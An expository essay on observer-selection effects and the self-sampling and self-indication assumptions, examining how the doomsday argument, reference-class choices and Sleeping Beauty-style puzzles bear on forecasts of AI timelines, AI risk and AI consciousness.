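# Typicality assumptions and observer selection in arguments about AI timelines and risk

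## What it means to treat ourselves as typical observers

Anthropic reasoning is the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist and from where and when they live. Cosmologists and philosophers developed it for questions such as how common life is in the universe, and some forecasters also apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability, such as being able to do any intellectual work that a person can do. An AI risk estimate is a probability that advanced AI causes a stated harm, usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Forecasters base most of these estimates on ordinary evidence such as trends in computing power, test results, and surveys of researchers.

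Anthropic arguments start from facts about ourselves. Each person has a birth rank, a position in the order of all human births. AI research has gone on for several decades. We live in the century in which many people expect AI to transform the world, and we could not easily tell our lives from simulated ones. Evolution produced human intelligence on this planet. Humanity has survived every danger it has met. Astronomers see no other civilizations. We appeared about 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, which is early if life can arise around the dimmest stars, since those will burn for trillions of years. People who draw conclusions about AI from most of these facts must assume something about how typical our position is, and they often leave that assumption unstated.

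### Observation selection effects

Suppose someone catches a hundred fish in a pond, all longer than six inches, using a net with holes that let anything shorter swim through. The catch is no evidence about how many small fish the pond holds, because it would look the same however many there were. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, borrows this case from the astronomer Arthur Eddington to introduce a less familiar kind of filter, called an observation selection effect. This filter limits the data because somebody has to exist, in a suitable place, for there to be any data, rather than because of how an instrument was made.

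The standard cosmic example is that every observer lives on a habitable planet or has ancestors who did. This would be true whether one planet in ten were habitable or one in a trillion. So we can infer very little about how common habitable planets are from the fact that Earth is habitable, or from the fact that intelligent life evolved here.

Surveying other intelligent species would not tell us how easily intelligence evolves. Bostrom imagines using telepathy to ask every intelligent species in the cosmos whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. They would all answer yes, however rarely it evolves, because the planets where it failed to evolve have nobody to reply. But if a theory made intelligent life so improbable that it would most likely have arisen nowhere, our existence would count against that theory.

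### Allowing for selection and expecting to be typical

The term "anthropic reasoning" often covers both the claim that we must allow for how our evidence was selected and the claim that we should expect to be ordinary among the observers who pass through the filter. In the pond example, allowing for selection means not concluding that there are no small fish. Expecting typicality means guessing that the fish in your hand is about average length for a fish over six inches. That guess is sensible if the fish came out of the net at random. It is much less clear what would justify a similar guess about ourselves, since nobody drew us from a group of observers.

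The physicist Lee Smolin, in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* (2004), accepts the claim about selection and rejects the one about typicality. His example of sound reasoning, which doesn't assume that we are typical observers, is the physicist Robert Dicke's reply to Paul Dirac. To explain a numerical match between the age of the universe and the mass of the proton, Dirac had proposed that a constant of nature changes over time. Dicke pointed out that intelligent life needs billions of years near a stable star, and that stars provide those conditions only in the era when the match holds.

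Smolin rejects the "principle of mediocrity", which holds that our civilization is typical of all civilizations in the universe. He tests the idea on himself by asking whether he lives in the most populous city or country on Earth, belongs to the largest ethnic group, or has a typical income. The answer is no each time, though he knows people who could say yes to some of these questions. Everyone is typical of some groups and untypical of others, so the principle has no content until someone names the group.

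Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, illustrate the objection with two theories about Jupiter. One predicts that intelligent beings live in its atmosphere and greatly outnumber humans. The other predicts that there are none. Someone who assumes typicality will reason that, if there are H humans and J jovians, the chance of being human is H/(H + J), and will multiply the first theory's likelihood by that factor. If the theory predicts a thousand jovians for every human, it becomes about a thousand times less likely relative to its rival, even though nobody has looked at Jupiter. Hartle and Srednicki call this the selection fallacy. The factor would be right if someone had picked an intelligent being at random from the solar system and reported the result, but nobody did.

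Defenders of typicality agree that we were not drawn at random from a set of observers. Don Page, in *Typicality Defended* (2007), grants Hartle and Srednicki that point but holds that we may calculate as though we had been. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, likewise argue that talk of sampling only expresses what an observer does not know. They compare the observer to a contestant who faces three closed doors, one of them hiding a prize. The contestant gives each door a probability of 1/3 without believing that anyone rolled dice to place the prize.

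Hartle and Srednicki disagree with Bostrom about what our evidence is. They take it to be that our data exist at least once, somewhere. Bostrom points out that in a large enough universe, random physical processes will produce brains with every possible observation, even though the chance of each is tiny. Suppose one theory gives the radiation left over from the Big Bang a temperature of 2.7 kelvin and another gives it 3.1. On both theories, somebody somewhere reads 2.7 off an instrument, so if our evidence is only that "somebody read 2.7", no telescope can ever decide between them. Bostrom finds this absurd. He instead takes the evidence to be "we read 2.7" and treats us as random observers, most of whom read 2.7 on the first theory and very few on the second. Hartle and Srednicki accept that our data cannot distinguish between models that each guarantee at least one copy of the data.

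Hartle and Srednicki's arithmetic, or at least their description of it, also has a problem. In their model, the universe passes through a series of cycles, each red or blue, and each cycle has a probability p of containing an observer. They give the probability that "we" exist and see red as 1 − (1 − p)^R, where R is the number of red cycles. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) points out that the same formula must then hold for blue. With one red cycle, one blue cycle and p = 0.9, each probability is 0.9, so the probabilities of two mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 1.8. The formula is correct as the probability that someone sees red, and Hartle and Srednicki describe their data that way elsewhere in their paper. But that reading brings back Bostrom's problem about the thermometer.

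Cosmologists who work with very large universes probably need some assumption of typicality, but it doesn't follow that we are typical of whatever group an argument requires. Azhar, in *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015), suggests testing each theory together with an assumption about how typical we are, then inferring how typical we are from the combination that does best.

### The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions

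To calculate with a typicality assumption, you have to choose a reference class, the set of observers from which you reason as if you were a random draw. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (Mike D., 2013) defines an observer as any conscious agent, human or not. Mike D. argues that the reference class must include at least every observer whose experience you could not tell from your own, since for all you know you are any one of them. How much further the class should extend is disputed.

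Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist. Stuart Armstrong, in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), breaks this into two steps. You first give each possible world the probability it would have if no question about observers arose. Then, within each world, you treat yourself as equally likely to be any member of the reference class there.

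The self-indication assumption, or SIA, is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random draw from all possible observers. It favors worlds that contain more observers in your situation. Bostrom used the name only for a premise to add to SSA, that your existence is by itself a reason to favor hypotheses on which many observers exist. Later writers mostly use it for the premise and SSA together.

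Both rules feed into Bayes' theorem in the usual way. Take the prior probability of each possible world W, multiply it by the likelihood, which is the probability of your evidence E if W is the real world, and rescale so that the results add up to 1. The rules differ only in the likelihood:

- Under SSA, P(E | W) = (number of observers in W with evidence E) ÷ (number of observers in W in the reference class).
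- Under SIA, P(E | W) is proportional to the number of observers in W with evidence E.

SSA and SIA differ on what the alternative to seeing E would have been. As *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) explains, under SSA another member of the reference class would have been drawn, whereas under SIA the observer who sees E would not have existed.

Some authors count observer-moments, brief stretches of one observer's experience, instead of whole observers. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* states both likelihoods in terms of observer-moments. Bostrom's motivating case is a man with severe amnesia, the only observer who ever exists, who spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another. At any given moment he should think he is twice as likely to be in the first room as in the second, but counting whole observers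 can't give this result because there is only one. The choice of unit matters most when lives differ in length, or when minds on fast computers have more experience per hour than minds on slow ones.

### A coin and a hundred rooms

A machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one person, in room 1. If tails, it creates a hundred people, one in each of rooms 1 to 100. (Bostrom's original, which he calls Incubator, has one person or two.) Everyone knows the set-up, but the rooms look alike and a curtain hides each room's number. You wake up in one of the rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

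Suppose the reference class is everyone the machine creates. So far your only evidence is that you have woken in some room, and everyone in either world has that same evidence. The SSA likelihood is therefore 1/1 for heads and 100/100 for tails, so heads keeps its prior probability of 1/2. Under SIA, the ratio of the heads likelihood to the tails likelihood is 1 to 100, because one person has your evidence in the heads world and a hundred have it in the tails world. Heads then has probability 1/(1 + 100) = 1/101, a little under 1 percent.

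Now you pull back the curtain and see the number 1. In each world exactly one person has this evidence. The SSA likelihood is 1/1 for heads and 1/100 for tails, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 1/100) = 100/101, or about 99 percent. Under SIA, heads has probability 1/2 because the number of people with this evidence is the same in both worlds.

Under both rules, seeing the number 1 on the wall multiplies the odds of heads to tails by a hundred. Under SSA the odds go from 1 to 1 up to 100 to 1, and under SIA from 1 to 100 up to 1 to 1. People who accept either rule therefore agree on how strongly being in room 1 favors heads, but they disagree on what the odds should be before anyone looks, because they disagree on whether waking up at all is evidence for the more crowded world.

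The coin's fairness doesn't settle the dispute. Bostrom shows that you can assign heads a probability of 1/2 either before or after you see your number, but not both. Any number from 2 to 100 would have proved that the coin landed tails and reduced your probability of heads to zero, so seeing the only remaining number has to raise it.

Many arguments about humanity's future have the same structure as this example. Some fact about us would hold for somebody under either of two hypotheses, but one hypothesis adds many other observers for whom the fact does not hold. The best known of these arguments is the doomsday argument from birth rank.

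### Who belongs in the reference class

Suppose that on tails the machine still puts a person in room 1 but fills the other 99 rooms with rocks. You know that you are a person, so you must be in room 1. Rocks observe nothing, and Bostrom leaves them out of the reference class. The SSA likelihood of your evidence is then 1 in both worlds, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. If we replace the rocks with chimpanzees, the answer depends on whether we include them in the reference class. If we do, the likelihood of your evidence on tails is 1/100 and the probability of heads rises to 100/101. If we don't, the probability of heads stays at 1/2, even though the coin and your own situation are the same in both calculations.

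Under SIA, the probability of heads is 1/2 whether the example uses rocks or chimpanzees. Radford Neal explains why in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). SIA, which Bostrom states as an extra premise added to SSA, multiplies the weight of each world by the size of its reference class. SSA then divides by the same number, so the size cancels and only the number of observers with your evidence matters. Crisford, in *What does a 1950s maths problem mean for the future of humanity?*, gives the example of Bob, who counts twice as many observers in some world as you do. Bob doubles the weight of that world and then halves it, so he ends up agreeing with you. The size cancels as long as the class includes everyone who could have had your evidence.

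Brewer and colleagues think the choice of reference class matters less than it seems to, even for people who sample from one. They argue from examples that the main conclusions stop depending on the class once it is large enough for the question being asked, and they leave the formal theory for a later paper. Bostrom thinks the exact boundary will not matter much for many purposes, but his list of unclear cases includes Neanderthals, people who have never heard of the reasoning in question, superintelligent computers and whatever humans may turn into. In the example of the coin and the rooms, one can stipulate that nobody like that is present. But an AI forecaster is partly trying to find out how many such minds there will be, so anyone who uses SSA in a forecast has to decide whether to count them.

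## The doomsday argument from birth rank, with and without AI minds

In the example of the coin and the hundred rooms, a low room number favors the outcome that creates fewer people. The doomsday argument treats a person's birth rank as the room number, and all humans, past and future, as the people in the rooms. Its conclusion is that the total number of humans is probably not vastly larger than the number born so far. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković credit the argument to the physicist Brandon Carter, who never published it, and to the philosopher John Leslie, who developed it at length from 1989.

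### From a birth rank to a forecast

*How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, from the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), gives about 117 billion births to date. PRB starts its count with two people in 190,000 BCE and applies an assumed birth rate to each period since then. The figure is rough because no population data exist for more than 99 percent of that time, but any rank below 200 billion gives the same result here.

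Suppose that, before considering your birth rank, you think it equally likely that 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, your chance of having any particular rank from 1 to N is 1/N if the total is N. The likelihood of being roughly the 117 billionth human is therefore 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion on the larger. The first likelihood is 1,000 times the second, so the odds in favor of the smaller total rise from even to 1,000 to 1, and its probability rises from 50 percent to 99.9 percent. If you had initially given the smaller total only a 1 percent chance, its probability would rise to about 91 percent.

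A total of 200 billion leaves room for 83 billion more births, which would take about six centuries at the roughly 135 million a year that PRB projects up to 2035. Reaching the larger total at that rate would take about one and a half million years. But the argument itself doesn't imply any particular date or a disaster, and a slow decline in births would fit it as well as a war would.

*The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) considers a whole range of possible totals instead of just two. It starts with a prior in which the probability of a total N is proportional to 1/N. SSA multiplies this by another 1/N, so the chance that the total reaches some large number N is about the number born so far divided by N. With 117 billion births so far, this gives a 5 percent chance that the total exceeds 2.3 trillion.

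### Cancellation under SIA

Under SIA, the odds before you consider your rank are 1,000 to 1 in favor of the larger total, because it contains 1,000 times as many observers. Learning your rank shifts the odds by the same factor in the other direction, which returns them to even. The two shifts cancel for any prior, so you keep whatever you believed based on ordinary evidence about asteroids, wars or AI.

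Bostrom and Ćirković trace this reply to the philosopher Dennis Dieks. They credit Kopf, Krtous and Page with first showing, in 1994, that the cancellation is exact, and say that Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have found this independently. Olum went further in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000) and tried to defend SIA itself.

Olum compares two experiments. In one, an experimenter tosses a fair coin and picks subjects at random from a huge pool, ten on heads and a thousand on tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. Being picked makes tails 100 times likelier than heads, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms brings you back to even odds. In the other experiment, she guarantees you a place whichever way the coin lands. Your being there is then no evidence about the coin, and a room number from 1 to 10 makes heads about 99 percent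 likely. The doomsday argument is sound if our existence resembles the guaranteed place. Olum thinks it resembles the random pick, because at most ten people could have had the guarantee and on tails the other 990 would have to reason differently from you, whereas in the real world everyone can reason in the same way.

He also finds it suspicious that anyone could learn about future disasters just from the number of people who have lived so far. By this reasoning, a gambler who planned to spend her winnings on space colonies would have to think that fair dice were likely to fall against her, since a win would put her among the very first humans.

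Bostrom and Ćirković reply with a thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe, one with a trillion times as many observers as the other, and are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary because the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely. Bostrom and Ćirković think this comes close to refuting SIA.

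Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories started out equally probable, but he suggests that they might not. If a stranger asked you for a dollar and promised you ten tomorrow, you would refuse. You would still refuse if he promised ten million, so your trust in him must fall as the promise grows. Perhaps a theory's initial probability should likewise fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes.

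Bostrom and Ćirković find the analogy weak. Scientists who prefer simple theories want few independent assumptions, not little matter, and cosmologists readily accept an infinite universe. They then change the story so that the two universes are the same size but one is a trillion times more densely populated, which makes a penalty on size irrelevant. The physicists run their experiment, it favors the emptier universe, and the philosopher loses a bet of ten thousand dollars. He decides that the experiment is far more likely to have given a misleading result, which had a one-in-a-million chance, than he is to be wrong, and he bets again. A penalty on the number of observers would stop him, but it would also cancel the effect of SIA and bring back the doomsday argument.

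In these stories nobody knows their rank among all the observers in the cosmos, so nothing offsets the extra weight SIA gives to universes with more observers. Monton (2002) argues in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank* that the doomsday argument works even for someone who doesn't know their rank, which would offset that weight. Bradley (2005) argues in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank* that Monton's construction fails.

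They all agree on the arithmetic of the cancellation but disagree about whether SIA is credible. Bostrom and Ćirković do not want to defend the doomsday argument either. In Bostrom's theory, the reference class can differ from one observer-moment to the next, so your reference class need not include people at other points in history. The argument is then inconclusive, because it depends on prior probabilities that nobody has to accept.

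### What the argument predicts about AI

So far the totals have included only humans. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) raises the possibility that, if civilizations commonly build machine intelligences that outlast them, a randomly chosen observer is more likely to be artificial than biological. Someone who accepts SSA and counts AI minds in the reference class can then infer that, because we are not artificial, futures in which artificial observers vastly outnumber us are less likely than we thought.

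The table below shows this calculation for five futures that each start with a probability of 20 percent. In the first four, 200 billion humans ever live. In the fourth, conscious AI minds bring the total number of observers to 200 trillion. The fifth has 200 trillion humans and no AI minds.

| Future | SSA, AI minds counted | SSA, only humans counted | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die out before making many AI minds | 33.3% | 25.0% | 20% |
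| Humans choose to make few AI minds and stay few themselves | 33.3% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Numerous AIs that are not conscious replace humans | 33.3% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Numerous conscious AIs replace humans | 0.033% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Humans spread widely without AI minds | 0.033% | 0.025% | 20% |

When AI minds count, SSA nearly eliminates both crowded futures and raises the probabilities of extinction, restraint and AI without consciousness by the same amount. The factor of 1,000 therefore raises the probability of early extinction only from 20 to 33 percent. Anyone who cites the argument as evidence for extinction has to explain why they ruled out restraint and AI without consciousness.

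When only humans count, the argument predicts an early end to human births. Replacement by AI would satisfy that prediction whether or not the AI is conscious, and so would people peacefully turning into something outside the reference class. The two versions of the argument move the estimated risk from AI in opposite directions. In the table, the probability of replacement by AI, conscious or not, starts at 40 percent. It falls to 33 percent if AI minds are in the reference class and rises to 50 percent if they are not. These figures depend on the five futures I chose to list, but the difference in direction comes from the reference class.

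Under SIA, the probabilities stay at 20 percent in both versions, because each future contains exactly one person with your birth rank. But Katja Grace has used SIA, together with the absence of visible alien civilizations, to argue that our prospects are worse than they look.

If the SSA argument against AI counts whole observers, it also gives almost no evidence against a single superintelligence, which adds only one observer to the total even if it runs for a million years. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) addresses this with a new principle that gives larger minds more weight. Under this principle, our being human is evidence against a future dominated by one enormous mind as well as a future with many small ones. The principle is a further assumption, and applying it requires a way to decide what makes a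 mind large.

Olum points out that, on Bostrom's treatment, the doomsday argument loses its force if there are many other civilizations. Suppose that other civilizations contain 10^20 AI minds whatever we do. If we add another 200 trillion, the total grows by only two parts in a million, so we can learn practically nothing from our position among observers about whether we will add them. Olum thinks it very strange that our prospects should depend on the contents of places that can never affect us.

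If a hypothesis predicts a large enough population, SSA also makes us so confident it is false that ordinary evidence can't change our minds. Lacki mentions predictions of spacefaring societies with more than 10^50 members. SSA counts so heavily against them that an astronomer who discovered one would have to conclude that somebody had faked the data. If AIs were going to be that numerous, no research into machine consciousness could persuade a believer in SSA that they were conscious. I take this as a reason to distrust the inference, because a method shouldn't be able to overrule every possible observation.

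### From "I am not an AI" to "AI will not be conscious"

A forum post, *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, argues for one of the three remaining explanations. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The post assumes that people build AI powerful enough to transform the world, that they fail to align it with human aims, and that consciousness becomes more prominent as minds become more capable, more numerous or longer-lasting. If the future is full of conscious AIs, any given observer should expect to be one of them. Since we are not AIs, the post concludes that AI probably won't be conscious. It allows that we may instead be a hugely unlikely exception, of a kind that must occur somewhere.

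Suppose a future has 200 billion humans and nearly 200 trillion AIs, and you think the AIs are equally likely to be conscious or not. If they are conscious, one observer in a thousand is human. If they aren't, every observer is human, and the AIs are like the rocks in the earlier example. Under SSA, finding that you are human raises the probability that the AIs lack consciousness from 50 to 99.9 percent.

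This result depends on assuming that the trillions of AIs will exist. In the table, where they are only one possibility, the probability of the future with unconscious AI rises from 20 to 33 percent, as does the probability of extinction. The assumption that alignment fails does not affect the calculation, since the same number of friendly conscious AIs would make us just as unusual. Under SIA the probabilities do not shift, because the number of humans with our evidence is the same whether or not the AIs are conscious.

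We can also test the inference on a case whose answer we know. PRB estimates that about 8 billion people had been born by 50,000 BCE, roughly one in fifteen of the births to date. A hunter of that time, told how many people would follow, could have argued at odds of 15 to 1 that those later people would lack consciousness, since otherwise he would expect to be one of them, and he would have been wrong. A defender can answer that the hunter had excellent reasons to think his descendants would be conscious, and that these outweigh a factor of 15. We have much weaker reasons for any opinion about AI consciousness, so a factor of 1,000 would matter more to us. That reply is fair, but it leaves the conclusion supported only by SSA and not by any evidence about AI itself.

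Brewer and colleagues, who accept the 1/N factor, agree that being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans make up a large share of conscious beings, though how weak depends on the question. If you start out thinking every possible share is equally likely, being human raises the probability that humans are the majority from 1/2 to 3/4, but it lowers the probability of a share below one in a thousand by a factor of 1,000. They also note that solipsism, the view that you are the only conscious being, fits this evidence best. The same reasoning would imply that ants, which vastly outnumber people, are almost certainly not conscious, a conclusion no biologist would accept on this basis.

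Schwitzgebel and Pober, in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, use typicality in almost the opposite way. They argue that we should presume aliens with sophisticated behavior are conscious, because otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious. They withdraw this presumption for machines that people design to mimic the outward signs of consciousness. So they too doubt that many AIs are conscious, but because of how people build them. That reason would apply equally to one AI or a trillion, so the design of AIs is a much better place to look for evidence about whether they are conscious.

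### An AI that reasons about its own rank

An AI could apply the doomsday argument to itself. *Can Anthropic's Models Reason Anthropically* recommends asking what a model can legitimately infer about its situation and the world that produced it, partly because the answers are easier to test than a model's reports about its consciousness.

Suppose an AI takes all AI minds as its reference class, and the total number created so far doubles every year. Lacki's formula gives about a 50 percent chance that the total never doubles again, so the AI should conclude that people are as likely as not to stop making AI minds within a year. A human who counts only humans gets a timescale of centuries from the same formula. An AI that counted both humans and AI minds would get a different result, depending on how many AI minds had already been created.

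The AI has no better grounds for SSA than we do, and under SIA its shift cancels just as ours does. Unlike us, an AI that is one of a thousand identical copies of a model may also have no way to know its rank, or even whether to count models, copies or conversations. Chip orders and data center plans would be far better evidence of how many AIs are coming.

### Arbitrary classes and early humans

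*Antropocentric Bias* objects that the reference class is arbitrary. It argues that unless observers are metaphysically special, we have no grounds for reasoning from the set of observers rather than from some other set of physical patterns.

Brewer and colleagues answer that the class need not have anything to do with consciousness. One can study a rock and draw conclusions about whatever set of rocks it represents. They also show that nested classes give compatible results. Your share of the genus *Homo*, for example, equals the share of *Homo* that is *Homo sapiens*, multiplied by your share of *Homo sapiens*. By the same rule,

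1/(all minds) = (humans/all minds) × 1/(humans).

Someone who counts only humans uses the last factor, while someone who also counts AI minds learns about the human share as well. The reference class must include whatever the question is about, so anyone asking how many AI minds there will be must count them. A broader class also gives a higher birth rank, and therefore a larger predicted total for that class.

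I think this answers the objection that different classes contradict each other, but it doesn't show that we are representative of AI minds. Everyone alive today was born before any large population of AI minds, if there ever is one, and we know that without any theory of observers.

*The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, another forum post, argues that people wonder about their place in history soon after they develop science, before they know enough to answer the question better, so those who ask are early by selection. This is plausible, but it replaces one reference class with another. If only people who puzzle over the argument count, the prediction is that such people will become rare, which could happen because somebody settles the question.

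A common objection to the doomsday argument is that it would have misled early humans. On PRB's figures, the first 5.85 billion people were all born before 50,000 BCE. Each could have concluded with 95 percent confidence that the human total would stay below twenty times their own birth rank, and all would have been wrong, because the total has already passed that limit. But they are 5 percent of the people born so far, which is the failure rate that 95 percent confidence allows. A commenter on *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* similarly argues that if every human who ever lives claims to be among the last 95 percent, 95 percent of them are right.

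Brewer and colleagues treat such cases as ordinary bad luck. Any statistical method will sometimes give a wrong answer because the data are misleading. For example, a person born in Monaco who knew nothing about other countries would overestimate Monaco's population. They treat the last survivor of a catastrophe the same way. Her position is evidence against a large past population, but she would have so much other evidence about the past that it would hardly change her estimate.

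So the existence of people who get it wrong does not refute the argument. But the 95 percent figure may still be wrong for you, because you know more about yourself than that you are human. Another commenter imagines taking ticket number 20 in a shop that has been open for a couple of hours, with customers arriving faster and faster, and asks whether the low number means that the shop will soon close. A reply describes a town where half the shops close at five and half never close, and where the tickets restart at 1 whenever a shop opens. If you walk into a shop at random and draw number 20, you should suspect that it closes at five. The ticket is informative there because you could have walked in at any time and drawn a much higher number. The next two objections concern whether anything comparable is true of being born.

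### Known chances

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, starts from the principle that if you know the chance of an event, you should usually assign it that probability. Suppose there is a known 1/2 chance that humanity dies out early, after 100 billion people, and a 1/2 chance that it lasts until 100 quadrillion have lived. You learn that you are the 70 billionth. A believer in the doomsday argument shifts the odds by a factor of a million toward early extinction. Thomas says your probability of early extinction should be 1/2, the known chance.

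His reason is that chances should guide belief when your evidence picks out exactly one person and time in every possible world it allows. "I am the 70 billionth human" does this, since each of the two worlds contains one such person. The chances therefore apply after you learn your rank, which implies that before learning it you should have favored the long future by about a million to one. Thomas accepts this because a person who knew nothing about who or when they were would be in such an odd state that we have no firm intuitions about what they should believe.

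The result matches SIA's, but Thomas rejects the usual story behind SIA, in which each world draws its inhabitants at random from a stock of possible people, so that each person is more likely to be chosen if the world is bigger. His argument assumes only the link between chance and belief. Of the answers to the doomsday argument, this one seems to me to need the fewest new assumptions, because nearly everyone already accepts that link for coins and dice.

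However, the principle doesn't directly answer the forum argument, because whether a certain kind of AI would be conscious isn't a matter of chance, though whether humanity survives the century may be. For such cases, Thomas suggests that when we call two hypotheses equally likely, we normally take for granted that we know who and where we are, so our birth rank is already part of the judgment and we shouldn't count it again.

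Thomas also admits that duplicates are a problem for his theory. If the long future consisted of a million distant copies of the same 100 billion people, you could not tell which copy you were, and his theory would make you extremely confident in the long future. Identical copies of an AI would routinely be in this position, and his theory implies that they should lean toward hypotheses on which there are more of them.

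### Lacki's Noonday argument

Lacki begins with a parable in which a student asks how many people are yet to be born. The teacher replies that we should not expect to live at the exact center of history, and that since 109 billion people have been born so far, we can be 95 percent confident that the number still to come is not between 98 and 119 billion. It might be zero or countless trillions. This Noonday argument is as valid as the popular form of the doomsday argument, that we should not expect to live very near the beginning or end of history. The same argument could be made about any other point, such as a third of the way through history.

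The parable shows that the argument doesn't depend on the strangeness of living near the start of history. In the Bayesian version, the conclusion comes from the factor 1/N, which would count against a large population even if the people in it had no order. The same factor counts against large numbers of aliens, or of any other observers unlike us, and Lacki argues that, taken to its limit, it leads to solipsism. He considers this sufficient reason to reject this use of SSA. He also criticizes SIA, since nobody really starts out believing that a galactic future is 10^20 times likelier than extinction by 2100 and then corrects for the current year.

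In his own framework, facts about which observer you are do not directly support or undermine a theory about the physical world. The theory has to make some physical outcome more or less probable. This is why he thinks the doomsday argument can work for an outside observer but fail when we apply it to ourselves.

Suppose a register lists every human who will ever live, and it has either 200 billion entries or 200 trillion. A non-human being opens it at random, without seeing how thick it is, and lands on entry number 117 billion. That physical event was 1,000 times more likely with the shorter register, so the being should conclude that the register is probably short. The person listed in that entry exists in both possible histories, with the same rank and memories, and no random selection made them who they are. From their perspective, then, nothing has happened that was more likely in the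 shorter history.

Defenders of SSA will say that not knowing which human you are justifies the same calculation, as ignorance does for the contestant facing three doors. But the contestant doesn't know how the host arranged the doors, and opening one gives information about that arrangement. On Lacki's account, learning that you are human number 117 billion gives no such information about how many humans will follow, and learning that you are not an AI gives none about whether AIs will be conscious.

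## Thought experiments and proofs about which rule is right

Philosophers test SSA and SIA on invented cases where one answer looks obviously right. Each rule fails some of these tests, so its defenders have to argue that its strange answer is correct or that the other rule gives stranger ones. A few recent authors have looked for general proofs instead, and others have proposed new rules or a way of deciding what to do without such a rule.

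### Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday, researchers tell Beauty about their plan, put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell one waking from another. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Philosophers call people who answer 1/2 "halfers" and people who answer 1/3 "thirders".

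Each waking in the Sleeping Beauty problem is an observer-moment. Under SIA, tails gets twice the weight of heads because it contains two wakings like hers, so her probability of heads is 1/3. Under SSA, it is 1/2 if her reference class contains only her own wakings. But if the class also contains a trillion wakings of other people, about one member in a trillion has her evidence on heads and two in a trillion on tails, so SSA also gives almost exactly 1/3.

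Adam Elga, the philosopher who made the problem famous, argued for 1/3 in two steps. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, so "tails and Monday" is as probable as "tails and Tuesday". If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, after her first waking. So "heads and Monday" is as probable as "tails and Monday". The three possibilities are equally likely, so each has probability 1/3.

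David Lewis replied that Beauty learns nothing when she wakes. She knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once whatever happened, so she should keep her Sunday answer of 1/2. Lewis then has to split the 1/2 probability of tails equally between Monday and Tuesday, so if Beauty learns that it is Monday, her probability for heads rises to 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3. This is awkward if the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, because she is then 2/3 confident that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads.

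Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, makes this consequence more extreme. In his version, Beauty wakes only once if a poker game at the end of the first day produces ten royal flushes in a row, and otherwise she wakes infinitely many times. A halfer who wakes is almost sure that she will wake infinitely many times. Then she learns that it is the first day. If she wakes infinitely many times, the chance that this is the first day is zero, so she becomes certain that she is about to see ten royal flushes. She would still be nearly certain if the number of wakings were 10^70 instead of infinite.

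Bets seem to offer a way to settle the question. Suppose that on Sunday Beauty accepts a bet that wins her $15 on tails and loses her $15 on heads. At each waking, a bookmaker offers her a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Someone who always gives heads a probability of 1/2 finds every one of these bets fair. If she takes them all, then on heads she loses $15 and wins $10, and on tails she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses $5 either way. A thirder turns down the bets on waking and avoids the guaranteed loss.

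But a halfer can also turn down these bets. She knows that she will decide the same way at every waking, so accepting means winning $10 on heads or losing $20 on tails, a bad deal if heads and tails are equally likely. We therefore can't infer Beauty's probability for heads from the bets she takes unless we also know whether she counts the payoff from one waking or both.

It is also unclear how much we can learn about cosmology from the Sleeping Beauty case. According to *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, one can argue that the classical model of a random experiment assumes an observer who exists before the experiment starts. Beauty exists on Sunday, and Lewis's argument depends on comparing her opinion then with her opinion on waking, whereas nobody had an opinion about the number of humans before being born.

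In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of philosophers, about 28 percent of respondents to the Sleeping Beauty question favored 1/3 and about 19 percent favored 1/2. The rest gave neither answer; some were undecided, for example, or did not know the problem well enough. These figures are good evidence that the question is still open, and weak evidence for 1/3. They are even weaker evidence for SIA, since someone can favor 1/3 because of the betting arguments without believing that our existence is evidence for a universe with many observers.

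### The presumptuous philosopher and his opposite numbers

The standard objection to SIA is the thought experiment of the presumptuous philosopher, who is confident, at odds of a trillion to one, that the universe is the one with more observers, even though physicists haven't tested this yet. Adelstein thinks the philosopher is right.

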